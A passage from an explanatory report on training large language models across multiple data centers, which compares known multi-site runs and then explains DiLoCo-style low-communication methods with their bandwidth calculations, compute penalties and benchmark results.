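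The run also recovered quickly from broken hardware. Google kept redundant copies of the model in the chips' memory and restarted from an intact one after a failure. Goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, rose from 85 to 97 percent for its largest training job. Failures therefore wasted little time, but goodput doesn't measure the slowdown from distance, because the time chips spend waiting for gradients during a step still counts as useful.

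Google used the same basic arrangement for Gemini 2.5. Its mid-2025 report, *Gemini 2.5*, describes synchronous data parallelism across several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers, but its account of the training hardware again omits the number of sites and the distances between them. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. Google attributes the rest to hardware failures, with about half lost to routine reconfiguration and half to rare cases in which reconfiguration didn't work. Google doesn't list waiting for other data centers as a separate loss, which suggests that it overlapped most of the communication between sites with computation.

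Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. After each one, the system dropped the affected group of chips and kept training on the rest, at about 97 percent of full speed, until the group recovered. Each failure delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the earlier method. Google designed the system for small, local failures and doesn't say whether it could handle the loss of a whole data center. One program coordinated all the chips, so the run depended on a central controller even though the chips were in several places.

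In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) identify sites that Google could have used. Three Google campuses around Omaha and Council Bluffs are about 15 miles (24 kilometers) from one another, and a fourth is about 50 miles (80 kilometers) away in Lincoln. The analysts expected the four to form a single gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026, and they describe a similar group around Columbus, Ohio. The distances suggest regional rather than continental training, but they don't establish where Google trained either Gemini model.

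### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, on more than one cluster. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in a company video excerpted in the online notes *GPT 4.5* that no single cluster had enough computing power and that the company "had to go to multicluster training". OpenAI has also said that it trained the model on Microsoft Azure "supercomputers", in the plural.

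Neither statement gives the number of sites or the distance between them. GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence for multi-site training than Gemini, because two clusters can be in neighboring buildings, while Google explicitly mentions several data centers for Gemini. Tootoonchian said that the GPT-4.5 run was at the edge of what OpenAI's systems could handle, and that the next tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance.

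There is less evidence about other developers. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, was already carrying out plans to train across several campuses, but this does not show that it had completed such a run. Li and colleagues cite a news report from the same year about a Chinese generative model that reportedly trained across several data centers with different types of GPUs. Developers have reason to keep such details to themselves. According to Patel and colleagues, developers have almost stopped publishing their methods for surviving hardware failures because these methods have become so valuable.

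### Networks built for longer distances

Microsoft has built a link about as long as the one in Nvidia's test, but for far more GPUs. It connects its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire. The Atlanta campus began operating in October 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company had to spread the work over distant places because of the availability of land and power. Its dedicated fiber network, the AI WAN, will eventually connect more sites across the United States.

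Microsoft says that this network allows several campuses to work on one training job, but in its announcements it does not name any model trained across its Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses or give a measured slowdown. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, said at the time that nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale.

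The link would be useful even if no training step spanned both campuses. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a system that assigns different kinds of work, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, to whichever site suits them. A developer could therefore use both campuses for one model while keeping each synchronized job at a single site.

Microsoft has added about 120,000 miles of fiber for the network. If that figure counts each strand in a cable separately, as telecom companies usually do, it is about a sixth of what Epoch AI's 23-site ring would need. The campuses are too far apart for a single local accident to affect more than one, but each has its own weak points. In Atlanta, Microsoft chose a site with a very reliable grid connection and did not install on-site generators or uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs. A grid failure there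 could halt half of a synchronized two-site run, and the other half would have to wait unless the software could continue without the Atlanta site.

In April 2026, Google announced that it can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites into one training cluster (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026, *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*). At 134,000 per data center, a million chips would need at least eight data centers. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, explain that traffic between sites uses a different network from the fast one that connects chips within a data center. Both announcements describe what the equipment can do, and neither reports a completed training run.

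Smaller companies can now rent GPUs in two-site clusters. In July 2026, the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced that it had connected two clusters of Nvidia H200 GPUs for WhiteFiber, a provider of AI computing. WhiteFiber began selling the service in October (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The data centers are 83 kilometers apart, and the link between them has a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second and a round-trip time of 0.9 milliseconds. At that bandwidth, the gradients of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 0.05 seconds to send.

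Haim writes in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that training was nearly as fast as at a single site, even with the method that required the most communication. Haim works for DriveNets, which sells the equipment, and doesn't say how many GPUs were used. The result is consistent with Nvidia's test, but it is weak evidence of how a run on 100,000 GPUs would perform.

### What is established at each distance

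| Distance between sites | Largest synchronized runs | Evidence on slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 km (neighboring buildings) | Meta's runs since Llama 4, on more than 100,000 GPUs | High utilization, but no comparison with a single building |
| Tens to hundreds of km (one region) | Possibly Google's Gemini runs, whose distances are undisclosed | Near single-site speed at 83 km, according to the vendor; 7% to 30% longer steps at about 200 km in Meta's simulations |
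| About 1,000 km (several states) | Nvidia's test on 3,072 GPUs | Less than 4% |
| Several thousand km (a continent) | Epoch AI's design, which exists only on paper | 4.5%, by calculation |

Frontier developers can clearly synchronize a run across buildings in one area. Google has probably done so across a region, since Kurian spoke of separate sites. Nvidia has shown that synchronized training works on a small scale across 1,000 kilometers. It is not yet known whether links of that length can carry enough data for a frontier run and stay reliable for months.

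Patel and colleagues calculate that a round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States takes 43 milliseconds, only about twice the delay in Nvidia's test. In 2024 they thought this latency would be hard to overcome in synchronous training. Nvidia's result suggests they were too pessimistic about runs with steps of several seconds, but it doesn't show whether the latency would be manageable in runs with shorter steps or less reliable links. Google has trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, but it used a low-communication method instead of synchronizing at every step.

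The strongest evidence at frontier scale is for sites about ten kilometers apart, but that distance offers the least protection against an attack or a regional blackout.

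## How does DiLoCo train a model with so little communication?

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) lets each replica train on its own for many steps before the replicas combine their changes. If they communicate once every 500 steps instead of after every step, they send 500 times less data. But replicas that train separately end up with different weights, so how well the method works depends on how it merges them.

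### Inner steps and outer steps

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) divides training into rounds. All M replicas of the model start round t with the same weights, θ(t−1). Each then takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without communicating with the others. These inner steps use AdamW, which adjusts each weight according to running averages of its past gradients. Replica i ends the round with its own weights, θᵢ(t).

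An outer step then merges the replicas:

Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)

Δ(t) = (Δ₁(t) + … + Δ_M(t)) ÷ M

v(t) = β × v(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × (Δ(t) + β × v(t))

Δᵢ(t) is the old weights minus replica i's new weights. DiLoCo treats this difference as if it were a gradient, so researchers call it an outer gradient. The old weights come first because optimizers subtract gradients. Δ(t) is the average of these differences over all replicas, and computing it is the only step that requires communication. The momentum, v(t), starts at zero and accumulates the averages from past rounds. The decay β sets how much of the momentum carries over from one round to the next, and the outer learning rate α sets the size of the outer step. The last two lines are a standard optimization rule called Nesterov momentum. Douillard and colleagues used α = 0.7, β = 0.9 and H = 500.

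Suppose two replicas start with a weight of 1.00 and end the first round at 0.90 and 0.96. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. The outer step is 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07), or about 0.093, so both replicas start the next round at about 0.907. If the average stays at 0.07 every round, the outer step grows toward 0.49, seven times the average. The step does not grow this way for a weight whose changes keep reversing direction.

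The main experiment trained a model with only 150 million weights. Each replica took 64,000 inner steps but communicated just 128 times, and the final model was about as accurate as one trained synchronously.

The idea predates large language models and comes from federated learning, which trains a shared model on many people's phones without collecting their data. In its basic form, each phone takes several steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the simplest optimizer), and a server averages the resulting weights, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) recounts. Researchers who used the same procedure to save bandwidth called it local SGD. Later work in federated learning added the outer optimizer. DiLoCo combined these ideas with AdamW and much longer rounds. Unlike its closest predecessor, it also keeps each replica's AdamW running averages from one round to the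 next, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). This is practical because the same replicas normally take part in every round, whereas a federated system usually samples different phones each time.

### How this differs from averaging and from synchronous training

With α = 1 and β = 0, the outer step would set the shared weights to the average of the replicas' weights, which is 0.93 in the example. Plain averaging works noticeably worse. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 512-million-weight model trained with eight replicas had a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.76 with Nesterov momentum and 2.87 without it.

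One likely reason is that averaging shrinks the update. Replicas that see different text change their weights in different directions, and many of these changes cancel out. Google researchers later found that different replicas' outer gradients are almost at right angles to one another. The average of M such vectors of equal length is 1/√M as long as each one, or about 35 percent as long with eight replicas. Momentum compensates by accumulating the part of the update that persists from round to round.

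Synchronous training avoids the problem because every replica computes its gradient at the same weights. In DiLoCo, the replicas have different weights after the first inner step, so they compute every later gradient for slightly different models. The two methods are equivalent only when H = 1 and the inner optimizer is plain SGD. Otherwise DiLoCo is a different training algorithm, and a developer has to test whether it produces an equally good model.

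A larger H means less communication, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* explains that longer rounds also let replicas drift further apart, which makes their average a less accurate estimate of the update that synchronous training would have made. Douillard and colleagues tried values from 50 to 2,000 and found little benefit in communicating more often than every 500 steps. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies both H and the outer optimizer's settings during training.

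### How much bandwidth it saves

Suppose two sites train a model with one trillion weights, and each inner step takes five seconds. At 16 bits per weight, the gradients total 16 terabits.

| Method | Data in each exchange | Time between exchanges | Average bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronizing at every step | 16 terabits | 5 seconds | 3.2 terabits per second |
| DiLoCo with H = 100 | 16 terabits | 500 seconds | 32 gigabits per second |
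| DiLoCo with H = 100 and 4-bit values | 4 terabits | 500 seconds | 8 gigabits per second |

With two sites, each would need eight gigabits per second, which a 10-gigabit business internet connection could carry. With eight sites in a ring, each would need 14 gigabits per second.

These averages assume that data flows all the time. In the original DiLoCo, it flows only between rounds, while the chips wait. On a link of 32 gigabits per second, sending 16 terabits takes 500 seconds. The 100 inner steps also take 500 seconds, so training would take twice as long. To limit the delay to 5 percent, the link would need to carry 640 gigabits per second, and it would sit idle between exchanges.

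Such pauses also occurred in INTELLECT-1, a run over the public internet that used DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes synchronizing. They therefore spent almost a sixth of their time on communication.

### Streaming DiLoCo

To remove these pauses, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes the schedule in two ways and the data format in one.

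The first change is to synchronize the model in fragments of a few layers each. Each fragment still goes H steps between exchanges, but different fragments are exchanged at different steps. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas merge the first at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. The total data sent stays the same, but less of it crosses the link at once. In a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, peak bandwidth falls by a factor of eight.

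The second change is to keep training while a fragment is in transit. A replica sends its outer gradient for the fragment and continues with its inner steps. After a fixed number of steps, τ, it receives the average of the replicas' outer gradients and applies the outer optimizer to the last synchronized version of the fragment. Its own copy has changed in the meantime, so it mixes the updated version with that copy, for example by averaging them. Longer delays make the merged fragment more out of date, but in tests, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. The researchers recommend at most five steps because longer delays save little more time.

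For the trillion-weight model with 16-bit values, 20 fragments of 0.8 terabits each could be exchanged one after another, each over five steps (25 seconds). The link would then carry a steady 32 gigabits per second, and the chips would never have to wait. In general, peak bandwidth falls to the average when the number of fragments times τ equals H.

The third change is quantization, sending each number with fewer bits. Streaming DiLoCo uses four bits, one for the sign and three for an exponent, so it rounds each value to a power of two. Replicas convert the values back to 32 bits before adding them, which prevents further rounding errors. Together, four-bit values and H = 100 reduce the total data sent 400-fold compared with synchronous training at 16 bits.

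Douillard, Donchev and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train a model with one billion weights on 250 billion tokens. With unlimited bandwidth, training would take 6.75 hours. Over a link of one gigabit per second, it would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with synchronous training.

In simulations, larger models sometimes needed less bandwidth because computation per step grew faster than the amount of data to send. This holds only if steps take longer as the model grows. A developer who adds chips to keep steps short loses this reduction in bandwidth.

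By the same arithmetic, at four bits per weight and H = 100, each link in Epoch AI's 23-site design would carry about 0.6 terabits per second in each direction instead of six petabits. One of the 7,500 optical channels planned for each link would be enough. This calculation covers only bandwidth, and nobody has tested whether such a large model would learn well this way.

### Sending only the largest changes

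Another way to reduce traffic is to send only some of the values, which is called sparsification. The usual method, top-k, sends the k largest and treats the rest as zero. In Streaming DiLoCo's tests, this harmed the model much more than rounding to four bits did.

Error feedback can repair much of the damage. Each replica stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes. Sarfi and colleagues built this into an algorithm called SparseLoCo. After a round of inner steps, each replica computes

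e ← β × e + Δᵢ

sent = Q(top-k(e))

e ← e − sent

where e is the stored remainder, Δᵢ is the replica's outer gradient, and Q is the quantization step. All replicas then average the values sent and subtract the result, multiplied by the outer learning rate, from the shared weights.

Small but persistent changes therefore get through eventually. With β = 0.95, if each round adds 0.1 to a stored value, it reaches 1 after 14 rounds, by which time it may be among the largest. Some information is still lost, because the stored remainder shrinks by 5 percent each round. *Covenant-72B* (2026), which describes using SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights, slightly overstates this when it says that error feedback avoids losing information.

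Sarfi and colleagues found that top-k worked poorly when they simply added it to DiLoCo, even with error feedback. They noticed that the remainder stored by error feedback resembles momentum, since both accumulate changes from past rounds. SparseLoCo therefore uses the remainder in place of Nesterov momentum, which solved the problem. In their tests, SparseLoCo matched or beat DiLoCo while sending only 1 to 3 percent of the values, at two bits each.

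DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), also sends only selected values, but does so at every step. Each replica builds up its own momentum, divides it into small blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. It then sends only the largest coefficients of each block and subtracts them from its momentum, so the momentum also serves as the store for error feedback. All replicas apply the same combined update, which keeps their weights identical. For a model with about 300 million weights, this reduced the data each chip sent per step from 637 to 7.5 megabytes.

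The table below compares the traffic in Sarfi and colleagues' tests, in which eight replicas trained a 512-million-weight model on ten billion tokens. DeMo and SparseLoCo both sent about 3 percent of the values. The totals count each replica's own messages once.

| Method | Size of each message | Number of exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training, 16-bit | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB |
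| DeMo, 8-bit | 40 MB | 2,445 | 98 GB |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit, H = 15 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit, H = 15 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

DeMo and DiLoCo sent similar amounts of data in these tests, but they suit different network links. DeMo's replicas have to exchange data at every step, so latency still matters. DiLoCo's replicas can tolerate high latency, but without streaming they have to send a large amount at once.

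SparseLoCo's advantage shrinks as the number of replicas grows. An all-reduce adds up values along the way, which keeps messages the same size. SparseLoCo's replicas each select different values, so in a ring they have to forward every replica's message to all the others. Based on the figures in the table, SparseLoCo sends 30 times less data per exchange than DiLoCo with two replicas, but only seven times less with eight. With about 60, the advantage would disappear. A central server that adds up the messages would avoid this forwarding.

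Another approach is to change the inner optimizer so that the replicas' changes agree more closely. According to *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026), adding replicas does harm partly because, when the total batch size is fixed, each replica processes less text per step. This makes AdamW's running averages less reliable, and each replica uses those averages to rescale its gradients before the replicas combine their changes. In *MuLoCo* (2025), Thérien, Huang and colleagues replaced AdamW with Muon, which adjusts a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the strength of the update in different directions. Muon's updates are more alike across replicas, so less is lost in averaging. MuLoCo can also use quantization and sparsification.

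### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo lets chips work while data is in transit, but all replicas still have to take the same number of steps, so a slow or broken one eventually holds up the rest. Google removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026), which divides the chips into learners that each train one replica at their own pace. The learners exchange fragments through a central synchronizer, called the syncer, instead of directly with one another.

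After every inner step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer waits only until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It then collects the fragment from those learners, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the result. Learners keep training in the meantime, and each overwrites its own copy of the fragment when the result arrives.

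Most of Google's experiments used eight learners and a quorum of one. Google divided the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size and merged one per step, which allowed two steps for sending each fragment.

A quorum of one keeps training going but can leave out learners that are only slightly late. The syncer therefore uses any spare time as a grace window. The time to spare is

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send)

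If steps take five seconds, τ is two, the quorum takes one second and the merge takes four, the slack is five seconds. The syncer uses part of that time as a grace window and includes any learners that report before it ends. In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, waiting for all eight learners gave an average score of 54.4 on text benchmarks. A quorum of one scored 51.4 without a grace window and 55.3 with one. With the window, the chips also stayed fully productive, while waiting for all eight learners reduced goodput to 84 percent.

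The syncer also has to allow for learners that have done different amounts of work. It gives each learner the weight

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

counting from the learner's last update. The second factor is the learner's batch size, because larger batches give more reliable gradients. If one learner takes half as many steps as another with the same batch size, it gets half the weight. A learner that takes the same number of steps with half the batch size gets a quarter.

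For most of the model, the syncer averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately. This prevents the shrinkage that plain averaging causes, so developers don't have to retune the outer optimizer whenever they change the number of learners. In tests with 16 learners, averaging this way clearly improved the model.

The syncer needs no AI chips. It stores only the model's weights and the outer optimizer's momentum, and its arithmetic is simple enough for ordinary processors. It acts as a single coordinator but consists of several parts, one for each learner. If a learner drops out, its part stays in place and the syncer gives that learner a weight of zero.

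Google's researchers compressed the outer gradients to four bits with almost no drop in accuracy, but compressing them to two bits raised the loss by 32 percent. SparseLoCo works with two bits, probably because error feedback adds the rounding errors back in later rounds.

By one calculation, synchronous training of a model with five billion weights across eight data centers needs 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep chips computing 95 percent of the time, if each step takes one second. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 with 4-bit values. With five-second steps, the three figures fall to 40, 0.68 and 0.17.

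Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions using Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. According to Douillard, the links between regions carried two to five gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide. Steps took about as long as with all learners in one data center. Synchronous training over the same links was more than ten to 20 times slower, but the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large synchronous run would arrange for more bandwidth.

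### What Decoupled DiLoCo gives up

Douillard, Rush and colleagues explain the design by analogy with the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several computers. The theorem concerns three properties, which they adapt to training:

- Consistency means that every chip works from the same, current version of the weights.
- Availability means that training continues when hardware fails.
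- Partition tolerance means that training continues when links between chips are slow or broken.

A distributed database can't guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network failures all at once. Synchronous training keeps every copy of the model consistent, so a broken chip or link can stop the run. Decoupled DiLoCo gives up that consistency so that training can continue when chips or links fail.

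In the original DiLoCo, the replicas' weights differ only during a round, because each outer step makes them identical again. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the learners may never all have the same weights at the same time. Training also depends on chance events, such as which learner reports first or when a link slows down, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models. This makes errors harder to trace. The system can log every exchange and failure so that engineers can repeat a run bit for bit.

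### What each site still needs

None of these DiLoCo variants reduces the communication within a learner. Each learner must have enough tightly linked chips to hold and train the whole model, because tensor and expert parallelism still move data at every inner step. With eight equal learners, a run on 100,000 chips still needs 12,500 at each learner's site. DeMo was originally even stricter, requiring the model to fit on a single chip. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) relaxed this requirement by splitting the model among the chips of one machine or group, but those chips still need fast links.

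At 32-bit precision, the weights and AdamW's running averages take up 12 bytes per weight. A model with one trillion weights therefore needs 12 terabytes, the memory of 150 H100 chips, before counting gradients and intermediate results. The 72-trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's design needs the memory of about 10,800 H100s at every site, however many sites share the work.

DiLoCo also stores the last synchronized weights and the outer momentum, which increases memory use by two-thirds. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the host computers' ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion weights, that reduces the extra chip memory to about 2 percent.

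A site too small to hold a replica of the model could take part only through pipeline parallelism, which would again require sites to exchange data for every microbatch.

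## How much compute or model quality do low-communication methods cost?

Low-communication training has three possible drawbacks. Chips may stand idle while replicas exchange updates. The run may need more computation to reach the same loss. If the developer adds no computation, the finished model may score lower on tests. Google's experiments show little or no drop in quality with two to eight replicas, but some smaller studies show a clear drop, and one shows a collapse. All the experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a frontier run.

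### Idle time

DiLoCo reduces the bandwidth needed between sites by less than it reduces the data sent. Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model, with each step taking 26 seconds. To keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, synchronous training needed about 324 gigabits per second between sites. DiLoCo with H = 100 sends a hundredth of the data but needed 34 gigabits per second, about a tenth as much, because its replicas stop computing during each exchange.

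Longer rounds make the pauses rarer but can make the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests in which DiLoCo's chips were busy 36 to 53 percent of the time with rounds of 100 steps, and 74 to 85 percent with rounds of 500. With the longer rounds, perplexity (e to the power of the loss) rose from 18.65 to 22.67, so the loss rose by about 0.2. For comparison, the loss fell by only 0.13 when Charles and colleagues increased model size from 1.3 billion to 2.4 billion weights.

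Google's training run across four US regions shows that a developer can remove nearly all of the time chips spend waiting for data exchanges, without long rounds of training between them. Each exchange among the run's eight learners finished within the time of one training step, so the chips kept computing throughout.

That run is evidence only about speed, because Douillard, Rush and colleagues give no test scores for its 12-billion-weight model and don't say how many tokens it trained on. In Google's announcement, Douillard compares a benchmark average of 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with 64.4 percent for synchronous training, but those figures are for versions of Google's Gemma 4 models, which differ in design from the four-region model.

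### How loss changes with model size and number of replicas

By 2024, researchers had tested the method on models with up to 1.1 billion weights, up from 150 million originally, and the results remained close to those of synchronous training. It was still unclear whether the method would do better or worse on larger models.

Charles and colleagues tested this with models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, using one, two, four or eight replicas and rounds of 30 steps. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method, so that neither ran with settings chosen for the other. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, using settings predicted from the smaller models. They trained nearly all the models on about 20 tokens per weight.

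Differences in loss look tiny, but they can correspond to a lot of computation. In these experiments, the loss of synchronous training fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of weights. The number of tokens grew along with N, so computation grew with N². The extra computation that DiLoCo would need to match synchronous training is therefore roughly

computation factor = (DiLoCo loss ÷ synchronous loss)^21

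where 21 is 2 ÷ 0.0953. A loss that is 1 percent higher costs about 23 percent more computation. The table shows the measured differences in loss, with the corresponding factor in brackets.

| Weights | Tokens | Synchronous loss | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.8 billion | 3.167 | +0.5% (1.10) | +1.5% (1.35) | +3.1% (1.90) |
| 550 million | 11 billion | 2.653 | +0.2% (1.03) | +0.7% (1.17) | +1.7% (1.42) |
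| 2.4 billion | 48 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% (0.97) | +0.3% (1.06) | +1.1% (1.25) |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% (0.96) | +0.3% (1.06) | Not tested |

Using more replicas increases the loss, but less so for larger models. With eight replicas, the extra computation falls from 90 percent for the smallest model in the table to 25 percent for the one with 2.4 billion weights. With two replicas, DiLoCo slightly outperforms synchronous training for models with at least 2.4 billion weights.

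But the improvement with size may not continue. The four-replica penalty was 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27 percent at four billion and 0.29 percent at ten billion. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models imply that four replicas would match synchronous training at about four billion weights, but they didn't. The curves also imply that eight replicas would match it at about ten billion, but the study didn't include an eight-replica model that large. Tuning the two largest models separately might have narrowed the gap.

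DiLoCo can beat synchronous training because of its outer step. Charles and colleagues also ran DiLoCo with a single replica, which has nothing to merge but still applies the outer momentum every 30 steps. Its loss was 0.1 to 0.4 percent lower than with ordinary synchronous training at every model size up to 2.4 billion weights. Averaging two replicas removes part of this benefit. A developer with one campus could also use the single-replica version, so the small gain with two replicas is not an advantage of spreading training across sites.

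A DiLoCo run can use extra computation without taking longer, because DiLoCo tolerates larger batches and the best batch size grows with the number of replicas. For a model with ten billion weights, the fitted formulas predict that the best batch with four replicas is about four times as large as the best synchronous batch. The run then needs about a quarter as many steps, and it can finish sooner if the developer has enough chips to process the larger batches at the same speed. The pattern held when Charles and colleagues trained models with up to 2.4 billion weights on four and 16 times the usual number of tokens, although they used at most four replicas in these tests.

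### Ten large sites or ten thousand small ones

Epoch AI concludes from these results that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. It estimates, in what it calls a naive extrapolation, that 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computation as centralized training to reach the same performance. Both figures fit a rule in which M replicas need M^0.195 times as much computation as one, so each eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the computation needed by 1.5.

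The starting point matters. Epoch AI compares eight replicas with single-replica DiLoCo, which is slightly better than ordinary synchronous training. For the model with 2.4 billion weights, the penalty is about 1.35 by that comparison and 1.25 against synchronous training. Charles and colleagues' formula for all sizes together is

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

which gives a penalty of 1.6 for eight replicas and almost nine for 10,000. But this formula assumes that replicas do the same proportional harm to models of every size, and the measurements show that they don't. A formula that lets the effect of replicas depend on model size predicted the 2.4-billion-weight results better.

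The penalty depends on the number of replicas that train separately, not the number of chips. Thousands of chips within one site can combine gradients at every step and act as a single DiLoCo replica. A project with ten large sites therefore has ten replicas, and Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of about 1.6, near the lower figure. A network of 10,000 small data centers or home computers can't combine its members into so few replicas because they have only slow links to one another.

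A developer can also reduce the number of replicas by synchronizing nearby sites at every step and using DiLoCo only between regions. If Epoch AI's 23 sites formed four such groups, the table's four-replica column would apply. Even a 6 percent penalty would be more than the 4.5 percent delay Epoch AI calculated for synchronizing all 23 sites over dedicated fiber. DiLoCo therefore makes most sense for a developer who can't get enough fiber, or who wants a run that can survive the loss of a site.

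There is little evidence about runs with between eight and 10,000 replicas. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes tests with up to 128 replicas, far more than earlier studies had used. The models were small, with 178 million and 512 million weights. Every low-communication method tested fell further behind synchronous training as replicas were added. A different merging rule, borrowed from work on combining separately trained models, reduced the loss at every number of replicas. Google's team tried the same rule in Decoupled DiLoCo and found it worse than plain averaging, so the best way to merge seems to depend on the rest of the system.

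### Google's benchmark comparisons

Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared Decoupled DiLoCo with synchronous training on benchmarks instead of loss. They trained modified Gemma 4 models on text and images. The text average covers seven tests of reasoning, common sense and reading, and the vision average covers seven on photographs, charts and documents. The results below are for eight learners without hardware failures.

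| Model | Training tokens | Text: synchronous / Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision: synchronous / Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| 2 billion weights | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |
| 5 billion weights | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| 5 billion weights | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| 9 billion weights | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
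| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active weights | 170 billion | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

The largest of these runs used one trillion tokens, and its 0.3-point deficit on text is too small to mean much. In the same experiment, the text average for synchronous training varied between 69.7 and 70.1, depending on how many chip failures the researchers simulated.

On shorter runs, Decoupled DiLoCo may do slightly worse on vision tests. Its vision average was lower at all three sizes of dense model (models without experts), by 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 points. But in the longest runs, the deficit disappeared. With two billion weights, Decoupled DiLoCo trailed on both averages after 26 billion tokens and led on both after 1.3 trillion. This is encouraging because developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight.

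The mixture-of-experts result was harder to predict. These models need an extra training objective that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, and each learner can balance only its own tokens, not those of the whole run. The scores still stayed close, and a second model with 3.8 billion active weights, trained on 233 billion tokens, gave similar results. The model in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design has about a thousand times as many active weights, so this remains a small test of an important case.

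Increasing the number of learners from eight to 16 hurt model quality more. For the smallest model, trained on 26 billion tokens, the average text score hardly changed, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce this effect.

### Why loss shows a penalty that benchmarks don't

Charles and colleagues measured a penalty in loss for eight replicas, while the later Google paper reports that eight learners match synchronous training on benchmark averages. The two results are closer than they appear, because benchmark averages are a much coarser measure than loss.

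Training Google's model with two billion weights synchronously on ten times as many tokens raised its average score on text benchmarks from 55.1 to 61.8, so one point corresponds to roughly 40 percent more computation. Charles and colleagues' results imply a penalty of 25 percent in computation for a model of about this size, which should lower the average by around 0.65 points. The measured gap after 26 billion tokens was 0.7. A difference this small is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs, so "no loss" on a benchmark average is compatible with a penalty of perhaps 10 or 20 percent in computation.

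Some of the penalty has probably also disappeared, because Charles and colleagues used plain averaging, while Decoupled DiLoCo averages lengths and directions separately. The table shows how much this difference matters for a model with two billion weights trained on 26 billion tokens.

| Learners | Merging rule | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Plain averaging | 54.1 | 34.2 |
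| 8 | Separate lengths and directions | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 16 | Plain averaging | 52.7 | 28.2 |
| 16 | Separate lengths and directions | 54.5 | 33.6 |

The studies also differ in their data, tuning and amount of training per weight. Google's most favorable results come from runs that used 200 or more tokens per weight, ten times the amount in Charles and colleagues' main experiments.

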